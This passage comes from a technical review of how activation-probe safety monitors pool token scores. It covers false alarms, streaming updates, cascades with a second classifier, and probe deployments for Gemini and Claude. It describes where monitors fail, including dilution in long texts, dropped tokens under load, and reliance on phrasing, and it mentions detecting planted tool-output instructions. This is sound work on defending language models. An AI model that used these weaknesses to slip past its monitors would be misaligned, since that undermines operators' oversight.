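For example, SWiM flagged two harmless prompts that the new method correctly passed. In one, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too derivative as the name of a fictional disease. The other uses the invented name "brucillex syndrome". The new method also correctly passed passages about laboratory robots that handle bacteria and about growing cells for later use, which several other probes flagged.

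Most probes failed on conversations about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player tries to infect the world with a disease. A player who asks how to make a virus spread faster may spend several sentences using many of the same phrases as someone planning an attack. The difference is that the player is asking about a game, and requiring more high-scoring windows doesn't help if the whole conversation is about spreading a virus.

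The method also got worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Suppose every second token of an expert's harmless explanation scores 3 and the others score −2. Each 16-token window then scores 0.5, the same as the best window in message B. Even if only every fourth token scores 3, the windows score −0.75, well above message A's −1.5. The rule can reduce the effect of one alarming word, but it can't distinguish a text with many such words from one with sustained evidence. He and colleagues suggest that a monitor would need to look at the larger structure of the conversation to tell the two apart.

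### Where softmax and the mean do better

The Bio-Conv results are hard to reconcile with the claim that weighting high scores causes the errors. On Llama, softmax pooling came second with 53.53, behind the new method's 68.29. On Gemma, softmax scored 73.14 and the new method 73.99, while attention pooling scored 32.07 and the mean 26.12.

He and colleagues give a formula for their softmax probe with a temperature of 1, lower than the 5 used by McKenzie and colleagues. The lower temperature gives more weight to high scores if the scores have the same scale. If peaks mainly caused false alarms, the probe used by He and colleagues should have done worse than the mean. The mean may have failed because long conversations dilute high scores. Ordinary biology can also raise the average score of a harmless conversation.

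The rolling attention result fits the researchers' account better. This probe takes the maximum over windows and scored 19.58 on Bio-Conv with Llama, far below softmax. But it also has learned attention weights and a small neural network that the softmax probe lacks, so the maximum may not explain the whole gap.

The high-stakes test sets of McKenzie and colleagues favour other rules. The table averages the log-space AUROCs for the six sets:

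| Rule | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 69.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Softmax | 67.7 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Mean | 67.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| Top-k windows with penalty | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
| SWiM | 65.9 | 65.7 | 68.2 |
| Rolling attention | 62.8 | 60.1 | 68.4 |

Attention pooling has the best average on every model. The top-k method is fourth on Llama and Qwen and last on Gemma. According to the paper's text, it trails the strongest probe by at most 1.4 points, but the scores for the individual sets give gaps of 3.2, 2.4 and 4.4 points. In plain AUROC, the top-k method has the highest average on all three models. That advantage must come from the part of the ROC curve with higher false positive rates, where a monitor with a strict threshold never operates.

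Text length alone doesn't explain these results, although the researchers suggest it as one reason. The conversations in ToolACE and the medical reports in MT Samples have almost the same average length, about 800 tokens. On Llama, the top-k method scored highest on ToolACE, with 55.60, but on MT Samples its 79.92 was behind attention pooling at 90.30 and the mean at 88.48. Evidence of high stakes may be spread throughout a medical report, so keeping only the highest-scoring windows would discard much of it.

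High scores can also be the most useful evidence when the target occupies only a small part of the text. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) used cross-validation to choose among the mean, the maximum, the last token and a sliding-window maximum for probes that look for security flaws in code. The maximum was chosen for four models and the sliding-window maximum for the fifth. A flaw may be in a single line, so averaging over the whole program would dilute its scores.

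### False alarms without a maximum

Probes can react to alarming words even if their pooling rule doesn't favour high scores. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes without pooling, using only the last token's activation, which an alarming word earlier in the prompt can still affect. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a collection built to provoke unnecessary refusals with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?".

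Phrasing had a large effect too. Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful parts of requests but kept the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37% of the new requests as harmless. After a language model rephrased the requests, this rose to 83 to 100%. Much of the effect probably arose because the harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections and differed in style.

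Training on better-matched examples doesn't remove the problem completely. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The probes averaged the activations of the last eight tokens. On kinds of XSTest prompts absent from training, they reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so they had learned more than a list of words.

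But the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of 1,319 prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, that sound harmful but are labelled safe. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms were specific to prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos used the default threshold of 0 without adjusting it for the new data. A stricter threshold would have reduced these rates, but the probes would also have missed more of the toxic prompts, of which they caught only 59 to 81%.

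These results weaken the argument that harmless domain data has already been tried, so the pooling rule must be at fault. A training set can contain thousands of harmless biology texts and still have few that closely match the harmful ones. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and reports better results on such pairs in a small pilot study. Removing the most predictive words from prompts lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, which is far worse than guessing and means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones.

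Taking the maximum token score does not have to cause more false alarms if training targets the tokens that trigger them. Alfano and colleagues trained their cybersecurity probes with a softmax-weighted loss within each labelled passage. On a harmless passage, this loss puts the most weight on the high scores that could cause a false alarm.

At the 5% setting, the single-token probe flagged only 3.7% of the 750 harmless requests in CyberSecEval, which come from a test for unnecessary refusals. The recurrent probe flagged 5.7% and attention pooling 6.3%. The single-token probe is the closest of the three to hardmax, so it should be the most vulnerable to an isolated word. But it also caught fewer attacks, and the partial AUROCs of the three probes were nearly equal, at 0.866, 0.867 and 0.873. Taking the maximum of separate token scores had no clear disadvantage on these requests.

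## Rules in deployed monitors

A monitor that scores a reply while the model writes it has to update the score at every token. All the main pooling rules allow this with little memory, but a high score fades under some rules as harmless text follows and stays under others. Operators can use a more sensitive rule for the first check if they send suspicious texts to a second classifier instead of blocking them.

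### Updating the score at each token

A monitor computes the mean by storing the sum of the scores and the number of tokens. For hardmax, it stores the highest score so far. For top-k pooling, it stores the k highest scores and replaces the lowest of them whenever a new score exceeds it. Memory use stays low only if k is fixed. If k were 8% of the tokens, a million-token text would require storing 80,000 scores.

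Softmax and attention pooling look harder, because each new token changes the weights of all earlier ones. But a new token shrinks all the earlier weights by the same factor, so the monitor can treat the earlier tokens as a block. The token-by-token update from Kramár and colleagues, Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Aₜ₋₁), therefore needs only two stored numbers per head: the weighted average so far, A, and the logarithm of the total unnormalised weight, ℓ. If the new token has query value sₜ and value vₜ, the monitor calculates βₜ, the token's share of the total weight, in two steps:

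ℓₜ = ln(e^(ℓₜ₋₁) + e^(sₜ))

βₜ = e^(sₜ − ℓₜ)

For softmax pooling, vₜ is the token score and sₜ is the score divided by the temperature. The table shows the update for three tokens:

| Token | Query value s | Value v | ℓ | β | Average A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 5.05 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 2.41 | 0.24 | 3.32 |

Computing the average from all three tokens at once gives the same result: (−2 + 6e² − 2e)/(1 + e² + e) = 3.32.

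The monitor stores the logarithm of the total weight because the weight itself can overflow. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, e^s overflows once s exceeds about 88. To avoid overflow in intermediate steps too, the monitor sets m to the larger of ℓₜ₋₁ and sₜ and calculates ℓₜ as m + ln(e^(ℓₜ₋₁−m) + e^(sₜ−m)), where neither exponent exceeds 0.

A rolling mean needs a buffer of recent scores so that the monitor can drop the oldest. For rolling attention with ten heads and ten-token windows, the buffer holds 200 numbers, 100 from the queries and 100 from the values. An exponential moving average (EMA) needs only its latest value.

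| Rule | Stored for each text | Can the running score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum and count | Yes |
| Softmax or attention | A and ℓ for each head | Yes |
| Hardmax | Highest score | No |
| Top-k, fixed k | k highest scores | Not after the first k tokens |
| Rolling mean | Last T scores | Yes |
| EMA | Latest average | Yes |

### Stopping at the first high score

Suppose the eight high tokens of message B are at positions 11 to 18. The running mean reaches 0.22 at token 18, then falls to −1.60 by the end. A monitor with a threshold of 0 lets the message through if it checks only at the end, but stops it at token 17 if it checks after every token.

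A monitor that stops the first time its score crosses the threshold applies hardmax over time, whatever pooling rule the developer used in training. If the score is a running mean, a later fall in the mean makes no difference, because the monitor has already acted.

First-crossing decisions also make the result of a running mean depend on where the high tokens are. If the high tokens of message B were at positions 51 to 58, the running mean would never rise above −1.31. The single high token in message A would push the running mean above 0 only if it were one of the first three tokens. An operator could reduce this effect by waiting for a minimum number of tokens before the first check. An EMA or a rolling mean treats early and late passages more evenly, because neither gives much weight to much earlier tokens.

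As with hardmax on long texts, each check is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the effect for repeated attempts by an AI agent at one task. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of causing an alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40.1% chance of causing at least one. If the attempts are not assumed to be independent, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Successive running scores are far from independent, so a reply has fewer separate chances for a false alarm than it has tokens.

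The operator therefore has to set the threshold using the highest running score in each complete harmless exchange, not individual token scores. Gao also gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate. At 95% confidence, a rate of 5% requires 59 cases, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 by the same formula.

A threshold that limits false alarms may detect no unsafe cases. In one of Gao's tests, a probe on averaged activations predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, with an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. With a threshold set to limit false alarms to 5% over ten attempts, the probe detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and considers the test too small for a firm conclusion.

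A monitor can also require two high scores. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds monitors from yes-or-no features, each of which fires at a token when one interpretable component of the activation exceeds a threshold. The system can track whether each feature fired at the latest token, at any token so far, or at least twice. "Any token" is hardmax with a threshold, and "at least twice" compares the second-highest score with the same threshold.

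In the earlier example of chance peaks, hardmax flagged 9.5% of harmless 10,000-token texts. Requiring two high scores would reduce this to 0.5%. The reduction is smaller when high scores cluster, because a second high score then often directly follows the first.

Spanioli and David report that 61% of the features in their finished monitors use one of the two rules that cover the whole text. Those rules make up two thirds of the options, so this is weak evidence that they work better. Monitors limited to the last token of a single layer were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than a much larger probe, and giving them access to all tokens and layers closed most of that gap. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of more tokens from the benefit of more layers.

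### Delays and missing tokens

The rule also affects how quickly a monitor reacts. Suppose the high tokens of message B begin after a long run of tokens that score −2, and the threshold is 0. Hardmax and an EMA with α = 0.5 cross the threshold at the first high token. An EMA with α = 0.1 crosses it at the fifth, and a 16-token rolling mean at the seventh. In practice each rule would have its own threshold, but more smoothing generally delays the alarm.

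The software that runs the model can add to the delay. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live traffic. The library's version for vLLM, a widely used serving program, lets at least one more token through after an alarm, and a few more under heavy load, because vLLM plans each step for a whole batch of requests before it checks for cancellations.

Batching also makes the stored numbers harder to manage, because one step can mix tokens from many users' requests, and their order changes from step to step. If the monitor added one user's token score to another's running average, both results would be wrong. Khatri's library works out at every step which request each activation belongs to, and creates a separate copy of the probe for each request.

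An operator can avoid slowing the model by running probes in the background. If a background probe falls behind, Khatri's library by default discards the oldest activations still waiting. The operator can also set the library to score only every second token. Both shortcuts affect the mean little, but they can drop the one token that determines the hardmax score. A monitor that skips every second token has a 50% chance of missing the high token in message A, but it always scores four of the eight neighbouring high tokens in message B.

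Computation is a smaller obstacle. When Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their monitors at once in vLLM, it kept 97 to 98% of its normal speed.

### Sending suspicious texts to a second classifier

In a cascade, a probe sends suspicious texts to a slower, more accurate classifier. The probe's false alarms only add computation, but an attack it misses never reaches the classifier. This favours a more sensitive pooling rule or a lower threshold for the probe.

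For example, suppose 100 messages in a million are harmful. Probe X catches 80% of them and flags 1% of harmless messages. Probe Y catches 95% and flags 5%. The second classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| First check | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages refused | Messages sent to second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 80 | 10,000 | 0 |
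| Y alone | 95 | 50,000 | 0 |
| X, then classifier | 72 | 100 | 10,079 |
| Y, then classifier | 86 | 500 | 50,090 |

Used alone, Y would refuse one harmless message in 20. In a cascade, it catches 14 more harmful messages than X but leads to 400 more refusals and about 40,000 more runs of the second classifier. The example assumes that harmless messages flagged by the probe are no harder than others for the second classifier. This assumption is more plausible if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a fine-tuned language model's scores than two fine-tuned models' scores did with each other.

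Some sensitive rules would require too much compute even in a cascade. Plain hardmax with a threshold set on short texts, for example, would send most very long prompts to the second classifier, and these take the most compute to reread. A million-token prompt contains as much text as 10,000 messages of 100 tokens.

If the second classifier clears an exchange partway through a reply, a running maximum stays above the threshold, so the monitor would trigger a new check at every later token unless it resets the score. An EMA can fall back below the threshold without a reset.

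Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. It passes texts with probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. The language model therefore never checks an isolated score that is high enough to cross the upper threshold. On their cyberattack tests, sending about 8% of texts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

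Cunningham, Wei and colleagues have the second classifier check every text that the probe flags, but they still include the probe's score in the result:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Smoothing still helps in a cascade. With a final threshold of 0 and a hardmax probe score of 6 for message A, the classifier would have to score the message below −7.3 to clear it. An EMA at α = 0.5 would lower the probe's score to 2, so a classifier score below −2.4 would be enough.

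### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the cyberattack probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. They don't say which pooling rule the deployed probes use, so the rolling attention probe, which they selected for further experiments, may not be the one in Gemini. Their study covers only prompts, so it didn't test whether any of the rules could stop a reply partway through.

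Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran Anthropic's system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system evaluated real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second classifier therefore cleared about 109 exchanges for every one that the system would have refused.

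The deployed probe presumably used an EMA, since the researchers recommend it for deployment and used it in their other tests. They don't confirm this or give the value of α in their description of the production system.

The table compares the new system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the test's target questions about weapons.

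| System | Computation, oldest system = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then language model and probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

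The new system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Most of the compute saving doesn't depend on the pooling rule. In the cascade of two language models, the first model accounted for about 77% of the compute, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none would reduce the total from 27.8 to about 6.4. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10% would then reduce it to 3.5, the figure in the table. The pooling rule can affect only this second reduction, which the probe's training data, layers and threshold can also affect.

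The refusal rates don't isolate the effect of the pooling rule either. Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original system's 0.38%. But in the table, the oldest system refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the single exchange classifier and the cascade of two language models both refused less than the new system. The 0.05% also includes refusals of any harmful requests in the traffic, so it is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

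The new system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery, which is very little evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. The systems also protected different Claude models and used different classifiers, so none of these comparisons changed only the pooling rule.

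### Newer deployments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes another cascade, in which a probe screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity requests and sends whatever it flags to a language model classifier. The final decision again combines both results. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, where dilution and chance peaks matter most. The card's description of these safeguards doesn't specify a pooling rule.

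Anthropic does not name a pooling rule in its description of the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5. The company explains that it chose a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models, so the classifiers block more harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones.

Anthropic has another way to make false alarms in biology less disruptive. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology, so a user whose harmless question was flagged can still get an answer.
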